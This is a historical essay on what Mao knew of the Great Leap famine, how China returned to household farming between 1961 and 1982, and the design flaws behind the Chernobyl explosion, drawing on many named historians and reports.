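In 1958 Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, announced a Great Leap Forward that would industrialise China and bring full communism within a few years. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. Estimates for 1959–61 run from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, most of them in the countryside. Mao learned of starvation in the first year and eased the campaign for a few months. After his defence minister criticised the Leap in July 1959, Mao revived it in a harsher form, and most of the deaths followed.

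In late 1956 the premier, Zhou Enlai, and other leaders worried that the state was merging farms too quickly, and their concern displeased Mao, according to *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China* (2016). In 1957 the party purged critics as "rightists". *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) notes that the purge sent many able officials away for re-education, which left fewer statisticians to forecast the 1959 harvest.

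The party also treated complaints of hunger as a sign of weak political belief. In August 1957 its newspaper, *People's Daily*, described a county in Shanxi where 90 per cent of collective farm members had complained of a grain shortage. The newspaper reported that after political education, only 10 per cent still thought they were short of grain (Schmalzer 2019, *China's Great Leap Famine*).

### Communes and false harvests

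By late 1958 most peasants belonged to communes, collective farms of about 10,000 to 100,000 members. They worked without wages and ate in communal dining halls. The government banned private storage and trade of grain and stopped peasants from moving away, so a village had to live on whatever grain the commune kept. After the autumn harvest the state collected, or "procured", part of the crop to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and build up reserves.

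The Leap also damaged the harvest. Officials told peasants to plant seedlings very close together and to plough a metre deep, methods that the London Review of Books' *Tombstone* calls an "agro-fantasy". China had copied Lysenko's doctrine, and close planting fits his claim that plants of the same species do not compete. In fact, crowded seedlings compete for light, water and nutrients. The drive to make steel took workers from the fields. Bramall found in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* that Sichuan's rural labour force fell by 17 per cent in a year, and that a tenth of the province's 1958 crop reportedly rotted unharvested.

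Meanwhile provincial officials competed to promise impossible harvests. A simple example shows the danger. Suppose a village of 500 people needs 100 tonnes of grain a year for food, seed and animal feed, and harvests 140 tonnes. If the state takes a quarter, it leaves 105 tonnes, which is just enough. But if the village leader reports 280 tonnes to outdo his neighbours, the state takes 70 tonnes, half the real crop, and leaves the villagers only 70. On paper they still have 210 tonnes, more than twice what they need, so when they say they are starving, the collector concludes that they are hiding grain.

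Each villager in the example has 140 kilograms for the year. Bramall calculates that rural people in Sichuan, the province with the most deaths, had 133 kilograms each in 1959, when they needed about 200. In reality, the state set quotas in advance from estimates of past harvests rather than taking a share of each reported harvest, so an exaggerated report could also raise later quotas.

### What Mao heard before July 1959

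Reports of hunger reached the top of the party before the communes existed. On 25 April 1958 the Central Committee's General Office circulated a summary of telephone reports describing acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in Gansu 795 people had died since December. The summary's compilers blamed local officials for failing to resell grain to hungry villages in time. Bernstein (2013) discusses the summary in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of Zhou's collection of Chinese archival documents. Bernstein thinks the obvious cause was that the state had collected the grain during an anti-rightist campaign, which pushed officials to extremes.

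It is unclear whether Mao read this summary, but by October 1958 he knew that people were starving. That month he expressed concern about 40,000 deaths from hunger in Yunnan. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) shows that in late autumn he condemned officials for making peasants do exhausting work without enough food or rest. He recognised that pressure on officials to avoid looking like rightists was a major cause of these abuses. He demanded that officials correct them, but he would not accept that this required giving up the Leap.

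According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, other leaders toured the countryside that autumn and confirmed the peasants' stories of shortages and unharvested crops. In February 1959 Mao called for changes at a party conference in Zhengzhou and criticised the practice of taking resources from richer villages to give to poorer ones. That spring he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. So Mao was receiving information, and he believed much of it.

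### Letting half the people die

On 25 March 1959 Mao spoke about grain and industry at a party meeting in Shanghai. According to the record in Zhou's collection, he said that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap, and that it was "better to let half the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. The Wilson Center's *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959) lists the Gansu provincial archives as the document's source and describes the document as central to scholarly debate about the Leap.

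In *A calamity made by man*, the journalist Mark O'Neill takes the remark literally and calls it irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it. Bernstein thinks Mao was exaggerating for effect, as he did when he spoke casually of half the population dying in a nuclear war. Bernstein points to Mao's concern about Yunnan five months earlier and about the 25.2 million soon afterwards.

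The historian Anthony Garnaut, whom Schmalzer quotes, argues that the "people" in Mao's remark were large industrial projects. Just before the remark, Mao urged his industrial planners to be forceful and relentless over the next three months. China had too little steel and money to finish every project, so on this reading he wanted to withhold resources from half of them and complete the rest. Garnaut also found that Zhou's published version omits a phrase that makes the industrial context clearer. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who wrote a history of the famine, doubts that Mao made the remark.

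Garnaut's reading fits the surrounding sentences best, and the remark is poor evidence that Mao planned to starve anyone. But the same record contains a less famous instruction about actual grain. Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop, and he told every province to copy Henan, which had collected its grain early. Bernstein thinks these words helped inspire the brutal collection that autumn. Some officials may also have taken the talk of death literally. In 1961 investigators in Sichuan reported that the former party secretary of a commune had said "a few dead is nothing". In his commune, 14.5 per cent of the members had died.

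### Peng Dehuai and the campaign against rightists

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, where the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a letter criticising the Leap. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. They think the state could have saved lives by reducing that autumn's procurement if the other leaders had believed him. But many of them doubted that harvests had fallen, or blamed any fall on lax enforcement of collective farming. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, adds that Peng was protesting less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase.

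Mao purged Peng and began a new campaign against rightists. In 1959–60 the party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and in May 1961 it admitted that 70 per cent of them had been wrongly labelled. Until Peng's purge, senior leaders had been fairly free to argue with Mao before a decision, provided they accepted it afterwards. Mao had also become harder to reach, because he had cut the meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that decided procurement, from twice a week to six times a year.

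The grain harvest per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959, but officials collected 39.7 per cent of the crop, the highest share on record. The state sold some of that grain back to villages that had been hit by disaster or grew crops other than grain. Even after these resales it kept 28 per cent, also a record. Mao had not made clear in March whether his one-third limit on the state's share applied before or after resales.

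Officials who had exaggerated the harvest now had to find the missing grain. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, superiors tortured local officials to force them to look for it, and these officials then went home and tortured villagers. One commune's party secretary announced that any official who refused to join the beatings was a rightist. Between 20 and 50 per cent of that commune's people died.

People who tried to tell the leadership about the famine took great risks. Zhou's collection contains six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial committees. In one, a county party secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters, including one from a propaganda official who wrote to Mao about mass starvation and exaggerated harvests. The authorities publicly humiliated the official and sent him to do hard labour. Some villagers in Shizhu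 walked to other counties to post their letters, which investigators who arrived later found "fairly accurate".

### The retreat

According to Bernstein's 2006 article, Mao expressed concern about deaths again in the spring of 1960 but did not apply enough pressure to stop them. In October he received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people, about 14 per cent of the population. The report shocked him, and he blamed class enemies among the lower officials and ordered investigations across the country.

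The government began to respond in the summer of 1960 by sending recent migrants to the cities back to their villages. It later let families cook at home again and grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and it sometimes ignored illegal trade in food. In January 1961 Mao told the Central Committee that building socialism should take half a century. That year the state sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and used up 30 million tons of reserves. China imported 4.5 million tonnes of grain in 1961, having exported 2.7 million in 1958. Some areas also tried contracts that let households farm their own plots.

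Liu Shaoqi, China's president and Mao's expected successor, visited his home village in Hunan in 1961, where a peasant told him that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Liu, who had supported the Leap, became a fierce critic of it and confronted Mao at a large party conference in January 1962. Ó Gráda compares him to Khrushchev, who had denounced Stalin in 1956. Liu fell from power in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's purge of the party from 1966, as did many officials who seemed to have resisted the Leap.

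Mao had therefore reversed much of the policy himself without accepting Peng's criticism. The party blamed "three years of natural disasters" for the famine until after Mao's death. In 1981 it officially listed the errors of the Leap and of the campaign that followed Lushan first among the causes, ahead of the weather and the Soviet government's cancellation of contracts.

### How many died

Nobody can count the famine's victims exactly, because the records are poor and historians have to estimate how many people would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand each year adds some 2.6 million famine deaths over four years. In 2011 a new official history of the party put the number at 10 million, according to Asia Sentinel's *China's Shiny New History* (2011). At the other extreme, Dikötter's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*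 argues for at least 45 million.

| Who made the estimate | Deaths (millions) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official party history | 10 | Asia Sentinel |
| Ansley Coale | 16.5 | Meng and colleagues |
| Judith Banister | 30 | Meng and colleagues |
| Cao Shuji | 32.5 | Bramall |
| Yang Jisheng | 36 | Bramall |
| Jung Chang and Jon Halliday | 38 | Bramall |
| Frank Dikötter | at least 45 | Dikötter |

Dikötter relies on archives that earlier demographers had not seen, including a list from Sichuan's security chief that put the province's deaths at 10.6 million. Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter reached his total by increasing Cao's figure by half. Dikötter also assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda thinks is implausibly low for such a poor country. Bramall warns that some officials exaggerated deaths to get their grain quotas reduced. The specialist demographers' range of 18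 to 32.5 million deaths is probably the safest estimate.

### Bernstein's case against Mao

Bernstein argues that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned. By late 1958 Mao had worked out that officials afraid of the rightist label were driving peasants too hard. After Lushan he started a harsher campaign against rightists and brought back the policies he had condemned. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have known the harm would be as great as before, or greater, and that he accepted it in pursuit of extreme ideological and economic goals. A warning Mao gave at a 1957 party meeting supports this view. He told officials not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he believed had turned Soviet peasants against their government.

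Ó Gráda puts more weight on ignorance. He thinks the leadership took a long time to understand the scale of the famine, partly because China had no secret police as well informed as the Soviet one. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening, and Liu had to visit his own village to find out. Ó Gráda holds Mao responsible for the policies but distinguishes "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" from knowingly starving millions. Schmalzer, writing eight years later, reports a growing consensus that the top leaders knew of the crisis and deliberately continued the policies.

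Bernstein's argument depends on what Mao knew before the winter of 1959–60, not on what he knew during it, when most reports reaching Beijing were false. The evidence for his earlier knowledge is good. Before Lushan, Mao had accurate information and believed much of it, but he would not give up the policy that caused the harm. He rejected the information at the fourth step, action. His campaign after Lushan then made officials too frightened to report honestly, so he was largely responsible for the distortion that followed.

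Mao's reasons for reviving the Leap are harder to establish. Peng had challenged its doctrine and Mao's judgement, so reviving it defended Mao's ideology and authority. Meng and colleagues also allow that the leaders may have been sincerely overoptimistic about the next harvest.

### Why productive regions starved

Using official figures for 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues calculated that rural people in 1959 still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day after the state had taken its grain. They estimated that people needed 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. If the average was enough, the famine must have come from food being shared unequally.

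They next compared death rates with grain production per head. Officials had falsified harvest figures during the Leap, so the researchers estimated each province's production from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to harvests in other years. Production and deaths had no clear link in normal years, but during the famine, provinces that produced more food per head had higher death rates. The researchers found the same pattern among 511 counties, where they measured the famine's severity by the number of survivors born in each year, as counted in the 1990 census.

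In their explanation, procurement was both progressive and inflexible. The state took a larger share from productive regions and set the amount in advance, based on the harvest it expected. The table shows their example of a country with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tons of grain. The state aims to give each of them 134 tons on average, so it takes 106 tons from region A and 29 from region B every year.

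| | Region A (better land) | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 |
| Procurement, fixed in advance | 106 | 29 |
| Harvest in a good year | 250 | 170 |
| Grain left in a good year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 |
| Grain left in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

In the bad year both harvests are 20 per cent smaller than in a good year. Together the two regions grow 336 tons, enough for everyone, yet region A goes hungry with the larger harvest. The general rule is simple:

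grain left = planned ration − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

Region A falls 40 tons short of its expected harvest and region B falls 27 short, so A loses more of its ration.

To estimate how much this mattered, Meng and colleagues predicted each province's harvest from its record up to two years earlier and compared the prediction with the actual harvest. Death rates were roughly flat where harvests met expectations and rose as the shortfall grew. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to inflexible procurement, depending on what else they control for. The estimate is lowest when they control for how zealously each province pursued the Leap. Productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous, so zeal does not explain why they suffered more.

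The calculation has some weak points. The main sample leaves out Sichuan, which had 9.4 million of the 32.5 million deaths in Cao's count. The survival threshold of 804 calories also looks too low. At the conversion rate that Meng and colleagues use, Sichuan's 133 kilograms of grain per head provided about 1,300 calories a day before subtracting seed and animal feed, yet the province still starved. Ó Gráda found that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where harvests fell most, though he cautions that this relies on official harvest data. These objections weaken the exact percentages more than the point about inflexibility. A state that set quotas in advance would have taken too much after a bad harvest even if every official had been honest.

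### How much to blame on local officials

Provincial leaders could make the quotas worse. According to Meng and colleagues, Kung and Chen (2011) found that political radicalism raised procurement and accounts for about 16 per cent of the deaths. Kung and Chen measured radicalism by the scale of each province's purge in 1957 and linked it to officials' concern for their careers. An ambitious leader could show his loyalty by delivering more grain than his province could spare. Sichuan's leader, Li Jingquan, kept sending grain to other provinces and the Soviet Union at the height of the famine.

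Bramall objects to laying the blame mainly on Mao and the provincial leaders. He argues that if their demands had determined where people died, the worst-hit counties in Sichuan should have been those with plenty of grain and good transport. He found no such pattern among 84 counties once he excluded five poor ones on the Himalayan plateau. He also estimates that drought caused only about a fifth of the fall in Sichuan's output in 1959 and less in the next two years, so weather cannot be the main explanation either.

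Pi and Guan are neighbouring counties on the fertile Chengdu plain, and Mao visited both in March 1958. Pi's officials set up the province's first commune and raised procurement from 48 million kilograms in 1956 to 135 million in 1959, more than half the crop. In 1960, 175 of every 1,000 people there died. Guan's officials raised procurement from 37 million kilograms in 1957 to only 50 million in 1959, and the county's death rate peaked at 50 per thousand. In nearby Shuangliu, the death rate never exceeded 37 per thousand.

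This is strong evidence that local officials could save lives, and that some did. It explains the differences between neighbouring counties better than it explains why deaths rose in almost all of them at once, and Bramall accepts that the leadership created the conditions for the famine by launching the Leap. He also infers the role of officials largely from variation that harvests, location and weather don't explain, and some of that variation may have had other causes. Local officials were not acting independently of Mao either, since in 1959–60 an official who kept grain in his county risked the label that Mao's campaign had given to millions of others.

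## China's return to household farming

In 1961 the eastern province of Anhui let peasant households farm collective land under contract, and its harvests began to recover from the Great Leap famine. Mao ended the trial the next year because he considered household farming capitalist. The party adopted much the same system for the whole country in 1982, six years after he died.

### What an extra hour earned

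Under the communes, peasants worked the land together in production teams of a few dozen households. A team leader credited each worker with points for each day's work, and after the harvest the team divided its grain according to those points. Under a household contract the team still owned the land, but each family farmed its own plots, delivered a fixed quota and kept whatever was left:

worker's grain in a team = (own points ÷ everyone's points) × team's grain

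household's grain under contract = own harvest − fixed quota

Suppose a team has 50 workers who each earn 10 points a day for 300 days. The team has 15,000 kilograms of grain to divide, so each point is worth 100 grams. One hour of careful weeding saves a kilogram of grain.

| What the worker does with the extra hour | Earnings in a team | Earnings under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds carefully, but nobody records it | 20 g | 1,000 g |
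| Weeds carefully and gets one extra point | about 120 g | 1,000 g |
| Stands idle in the field and gets one extra point | about 100 g | 0 g |

A worker in the team earns almost all of their income by turning up and very little by weeding well, because the other 49 workers share the grain that good weeding saves. Gaofeng Meng (2025) adds in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change* that teams also divided grain on egalitarian lines, which weakened the incentive further.

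### Anhui's trial and Mao's veto

The fullest account of the trial is the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Mao's Legacy in Anhui* (1989), a US government translation of a long report by the Chinese writer Wang Lixin. Wang wrote for a literary magazine and included whole conversations, so his quotations are less reliable than his dates and figures.

A 73-year-old peasant, Liu Qinglan, had asked his commune to let him farm in the hills with his sick son. They cleared about a hectare with hand tools, harvested 1,650 kilograms of grain and gave the commune 900. Liu told officials that many commune members would keep doing as little as possible unless they had fields of their own to look after. Zeng Xisheng, the party's first secretary in Anhui, heard the story in February 1961 and proposed "responsibility fields". Each household would get plots to tend according to its number of workers,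 and the team would award it points for the grain those plots produced.

Zeng was an unlikely reformer, since several million people had died in Anhui during the famine and he had admitted to Mao that his provincial committee treated falling output as rising output and mass deaths as isolated cases. According to Teiwes and Sun, two specialists in Chinese elite politics, his regional superior, Ke Qingshi, told Anhui to experiment with the method but not to popularise it. Zeng then asked Mao, who answered, "Try it out!" and said that an extra 50,000 tonnes of grain would be important. A few days later Mao sent word that the trial should be small. Zeng wrote to him about the scheme's benefits and defects, and Mao said nothing more.

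The wider leadership also knew about the trial. An archive record of the *report by the CCP Anhui Provincial Committee* (1961) shows that the Central Committee's General Office circulated the report on 3 May. In July Mao told Zeng he could extend the system everywhere once his officials saw no defects in it. By mid-October, 84 per cent of Anhui's production teams had adopted it.

Critics called the scheme individual farming in which peasants paid rent to the state. Zeng conceded that teams could favour some families when allocating fields, and would have to redraw the plots as families grew. He replied that leaders had also played favourites when awarding work points, and that his system at least raised output.

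In December 1961 Mao asked Zeng whether it was time to change the responsibility fields, since production had begun to revive. Zeng asked him to let them continue a little longer. Early in 1962, after a conference of 7,000 officials in Beijing, the leadership condemned the fields, accused Zeng of suppressing democracy and removed him from Anhui. His record in the famine gave it other grounds for dismissing him.

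Deng Zihui, who headed the party's Rural Work Department, argued for household contracts. In May 1962 he sent investigators to Dangtu county, where they found that yields had risen in 1961 and again in the early rice crop of 1962. A second investigation, in Su county, found the same. Zhang Qirui, who took part in both, recalled 24 years later that Deng Zihui had reported to Mao, who disagreed, and that Deng Zihui still meant to convince him. Deng Zihui argued for contracts again at a party conference that summer, and Mao criticised him severely. In September the Central Committee abolished his department.

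Deng Zihui had allies. Gaofeng Meng quotes Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, as saying in 1962 that peasants should use whatever mode of farming they saw fit, "legalising illegal practices as necessary". An online encyclopedia entry, *Three Freedoms and One Guarantee*, also lists Liu Shaoqi and the senior economic planner Chen Yun as supporters, though it is a weak source.

Mao framed the choice as one of doctrine, asking that year, "Do we want socialism or capitalism?" He had seen results from a trial that covered most of a province, and his question to Zeng in December shows he accepted that production was recovering. The trial was imperfect evidence, because any province would have recovered somewhat once the worst policies of the Leap ended. But in Wang's account Mao never claims that the contracts had failed. He tolerated them while people were starving and withdrew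 them when the danger passed. He rejected the information at the fourth step, action, because of ideology.

### Wan Li and the drought of 1978

Mao died in September 1976. The next month his successor as party chairman, Hua Guofeng, arrested the leading radicals known as the "Gang of Four". In June 1977 Wan Li became Anhui's first secretary after Deng Xiaoping raised the appointment with Hua.

Peasants had gained little from farming since the 1950s, and in 1978 Anhui suffered its worst drought in more than a century. According to Wang, the province's ten main reservoirs held less than half their usual water, and the rice harvest fell about 700,000 tonnes short. People left to beg in other provinces, and militiamen in Shanghai rounded them up and sent them home in sealed railway cars. That autumn a state television crew went to Fengyang county to film improvements in rural life but found abandoned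 houses and families in rags. The crew sent the Politburo a ten-minute film without commentary, and Wang writes that older leaders wept when they saw it.

Chen Yun told a party work conference that the People's Republic was nearly 30 years old and still had peasant beggars. He warned that if this went on, local party leaders might lead peasants into the towns to beg for food. Accurate information about rural poverty was therefore reaching the top of the party, and many leaders believed it, but they had not agreed on a remedy.

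The party still prohibited household farming. On 6 February 1979 Wan Li asked his provincial committee to try it anyway in one commune, Shannan. He said that some practices the party had criticised might have been right, and that the only way to find out was to test them. The province could pull the trial back if it led towards capitalism, he said, and send grain if the harvest failed. Zhao Shukai (2025), a former rural policy official, quotes the speech. Wan Li later listed breaking the ban on household quotas among the main battles of the reform (China Daily, 2016).

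The province had good results that autumn and formally endorsed household production in January 1980. Sichuan, under party secretary Zhao Ziyang, had begun relaxing farm policy earlier but was more cautious about contracts. In January 1979 Zhao told his officials to let people experiment a little, and his provincial committee tolerated household farming without approving it.

### The Xiaogang contract

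The most famous experiment took place in Xiaogang, a village in Fengyang county, where nearly 18 per cent of the rural population had died in 1959 and 1960. In the account given by WFSU's *The Secret Document That Transformed China* (2012), farmers met in a mud hut in 1978 and signed a secret contract that they thought might get them executed. Beijing Review reports that the collective had paid each villager about 25.8 yuan a year, and that the team's leaders chose household quotas after villagers refused to try quotas for small groups. The next harvest was 65.5 tonnes, four times the yearly average during the Cultural Revolution, according to China Daily. The National Museum of China now holds a paper with 18 thumbprints.

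Parts of the Xiaogang story are doubtful. The 8964 Museum dates the contract to 24 November, while CGTN's *China Footprint* dates it to December. The harvest comparison covers only one village in one year. More importantly, Xiaogang did not invent household contracts, which most of Anhui had used in 1961. The historian Huaiyin Li calls the story that reform came from peasant initiative the state's "standard representation". That story is convenient for the party, which had spent twenty years suppressing household contracts.

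Ma, an economist, credits ordinary people and argues that Deng and the party leadership mainly gave permission. But permission mattered a great deal. Gaofeng Meng notes that peasants in a Guizhou village had devised similar rules and kept them secret for more than ten years, and their success did not spread. In Xiaogang, higher officials protected the experiment, and Meng argues that Wan Li's policies had emboldened the farmers to begin it.

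### From a ban to a national policy

In May 1980 Deng Xiaoping told officials that household quotas would not harm the collective economy, because production teams would remain its main units. Wan Li, who now ran farm policy in Beijing, had the agricultural specialist Du Runsheng prepare a central document. Document 75 of September 1980 allowed household production in remote mountains and backward regions and ruled it out elsewhere. According to Zhao Shukai, the leadership still regarded the practice as a form of capitalism.

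The argument continued for more than a year. Wan Li recalled that some opponents had the power to stop things getting done. Hu Yaobang, the party's general secretary, told propaganda officials in July 1980 that working alone did not make a peasant a capitalist, and pointed out that serfs had often worked collectively. In July 1981 he ordered a new policy document, and he later chaired discussions of the draft. The No. 1 Document of January 1982 declared household production a form of the "socialist collective economy" and let farmers choose it freely.

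### What Hua and Deng did

Teiwes and Sun, in *Paradoxes of Post-Mao Rural Reform* (2016), reject the usual account that Deng defeated Hua, a stubborn Maoist, at the Central Committee meeting of December 1978 and then launched the reform. They found no sign that the two men disagreed about farming, according to a review by de Saint-Denis (2017). Hua had long experience of agriculture in Hunan and tolerated attempts at family farming in the poorest areas. Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, credits him with the first steps towards household contracting. Deng made only three vague comments on agriculture in this period and left the subject to Wan Li, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang.

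Deng defended household farming in 1962, but in September 1975, while Mao was still alive, he told a national conference that dividing collective land among households was a step backwards. It is hard to know whether he had changed his mind or was saying what his position required.

Teiwes and Sun think the state budget also mattered. Hua had put more state resources into the countryside, and Deng backed Zhao Ziyang's plan to reduce this burden on the budget. Household farming was one of the measures that made up for the cuts. The leaders did not expect it to become the national system, but the surprisingly large harvests of 1982 led to its adoption nationwide.

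Chen Yun's main contribution in 1978 was his warning about beggars. Du Runsheng, who did much of the drafting, said in 1998 that nobody had designed the reform in advance. Zhao Shukai agrees with Teiwes and Sun that historians have exaggerated Deng's role, though he gives more of the credit to Hu Yaobang. Some of Teiwes's evidence about Hua comes from Hua's family, and Teiwes advises checking such testimony closely. The case against the usual story does not depend on this testimony, since the documents of 1980 and 1982 show that the change was slow and contested.

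### How much household farming raised output

Farm output grew by an average of 7.7 per cent a year between 1978 and 1984, a total rise of more than half. The government had also raised the prices it paid for crops, and farmers were using more fertilizer and better seed. Lin (1992) tried to separate these causes in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*.

Lin used panel data, which track the same provinces over many years. Provinces changed to household farming at different speeds. If two provinces increased their fertilizer and labour equally, but one had converted far more of its teams, the difference in their growth would suggest how much the contracts contributed. Lin estimated that decollectivization accounted for about half of the growth in output by raising total factor productivity, the amount farmers produced from a given quantity of land, labour and other inputs. Higher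 state prices also helped, mainly because farmers responded by using more inputs. Other market reforms had very little effect.

Some critics object that growth began before household farming was widespread. Grain output rose by about 9 per cent in 1979, when few teams had contracted land to households. Part of Anhui's gains that year was recovery from a severe drought. Other critics credit chemical fertilizer, new seeds, or the irrigation works that communes had built before 1978 and that family farms inherited. These causes are hard to separate from the effects of household farming, because farmers who keep their surplus have more reason to buy fertilizer and maintain ditches. Lin's method accounts for fertilizer better than for old investments, whose benefits may have arrived at the same time as the contracts.

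Gaofeng Meng calls it misleading to say that household farming contributed nothing. He also accuses one sceptic, Xu, of Maoist leanings, but that accusation does not answer the objection. Lin's comparison between provinces is the stronger reply, because higher prices and better seed reached both early and late converters. His estimate of half is reasonable but approximate.

### Was anyone persuaded?

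In 1961 and 1962 Mao received favourable reports on household farming from Anhui's leader, local officials and his own rural department, and he punished the men who pressed the case. The trial he ended was far larger than the one Wan Li began in a single commune in 1979, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why the change took another twenty years. The change came under leaders who had not staked their authority on the communes as Mao had.

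Mao's death alone did not end the ban on household farming, which lasted several more years. De Saint-Denis notes that the leaders who followed him, including Deng, were still attached to collective farming. Poverty convinced them that something had to change, and good harvests made household contracts steadily harder to oppose. Some leaders were persuaded, and others gave in.

Opposition had also become safer. Zhao Shukai writes that in the 1980s the leadership did not demote officials for opposing household production, and even promoted some of them. Gaofeng Meng disagrees and says that Wan Li and Hu Yaobang replaced provincial secretaries who resisted. Even on Meng's account, the punishment was milder than during the Cultural Revolution, when the party persecuted Liu Shaoqi to death as its leading "capitalist roader".

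### "Seeking truth from facts"

The new leaders could not easily say Mao had been wrong, because their authority came from the party he had led. In February 1977 an editorial had pledged loyalty to whatever Mao decided, a formula its critics called the "two whatevers". Li Xin, the theorist most responsible for it, later described how hard it was to hold up Mao's banner while preparing for the return of Deng, whom Mao had condemned.

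Mao himself had used the phrase "seeking truth from facts", so a leader could test one of Mao's policies, find that it failed and abandon it while claiming to follow Mao's method. Wan Li's request for a trial in Shannan commune followed this reasoning, which let officials argue about grain yields without first settling whether Mao had betrayed socialism.

Deng relied on this distinction. Teiwes calls him the strongest pro-Mao voice at the work conference of late 1978, where he resisted a close examination of the Cultural Revolution. In September 1979 he had a colleague say in an anniversary speech that all Mao's policies had been correct and that the party's mistakes came from departing from his line. Later editing may also have exaggerated the slogan's part in his rise. In Deng's *Selected Works* of 1982, his remarks to officials in Jilin in September 1978 begin with an attack on the "two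 whatevers". The official chronology, published in 2004, places the criticism about two-thirds of the way through a talk mostly about the economy.

The party adjusted its doctrine on farming in the same way. The land remained collective property, so the leadership could call household production socialist in 1982 after calling it capitalist in 1980. Opponents could then accept the change without admitting that Deng Zihui had been right twenty years earlier. Officials could still apply the old doctrine in other disputes. Successful farmers soon began hiring workers, and officials argued throughout the 1980s about whether this was exploitation. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping said that the party should place some controls on hiring, and in August 1989 the Central Committee barred party members from hiring labour.

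## Chernobyl and Soviet openness

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Its designers had known for more than two years that its emergency shutdown system could briefly raise the power, but they had neither corrected the fault nor explained it to the operators. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader thirteen months earlier, had heard about the fault by July. In August a Soviet delegation left the fault out of its account to foreign experts. Gorbachev later described the accident as the event that opened the way to free expression in the Soviet Union.

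### Two flaws in the reactor

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction: uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split more atoms. The Chernobyl reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. Graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium, and water flowing through tubes carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed far fewer, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water.

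*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that this effect depended on the fuel. A newly loaded core contained extra absorbers, and losing all its water would have slowed the reaction. As the fuel burned, the designers let operators remove the absorbers to get more energy from it, and the effect reversed. Under 1 per cent of neutrons emerge after a delay, which gives control systems time to react. If the reaction speeds up by more than that share, power multiplies in a fraction of a second. With used fuel, losing all the water would have sped up the reaction by four to five times that share.

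The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. Lowering the rod pushed the graphite down into the lower water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so this effect lasted about three seconds, and full insertion took 18. The effect was dangerous only if many rods were lowered from the top.

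On the night of the accident, the operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The reactor's power had dropped almost to nothing, and they had raised most of the 211 control rods to bring it back. The equivalent of about eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required at least 15. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established, and within seconds the reactor blew up. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive, though they say nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

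### Who knew before 1986

The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), writes that scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK reactor, had worried about its design since the early 1970s. He writes that at least one official lost his job for pointing out defects.

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, found that the specialists who studied the accident had understood that the reactor's characteristics were responsible. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system, which the industry installed only after Chernobyl. Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, said in 1986 that he had never heard of the Leningrad accident.

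In November and December 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, measured the rise in power that the control rods caused. Unit 4 exploded 28 months later. The Kurchatov Institute warned of the danger and suggested redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number of rods that operators could fully raise. The chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it would set a limit of 150 rods, but it never did. Ignalina's operators also described the effect in a note of 2 February 1984, and Forgotten Chernobyl, a website about the disaster, lists the Chernobyl plant among the recipients.

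A warning had been sent to the plant, but nobody rewrote the control room instructions, which treated the minimum of 15 rods as a way of keeping power even across the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that no RBMK document mentioned that the shutdown system could increase power. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and had an interest in saying this, but Shteynberg's commission reached the same conclusion.

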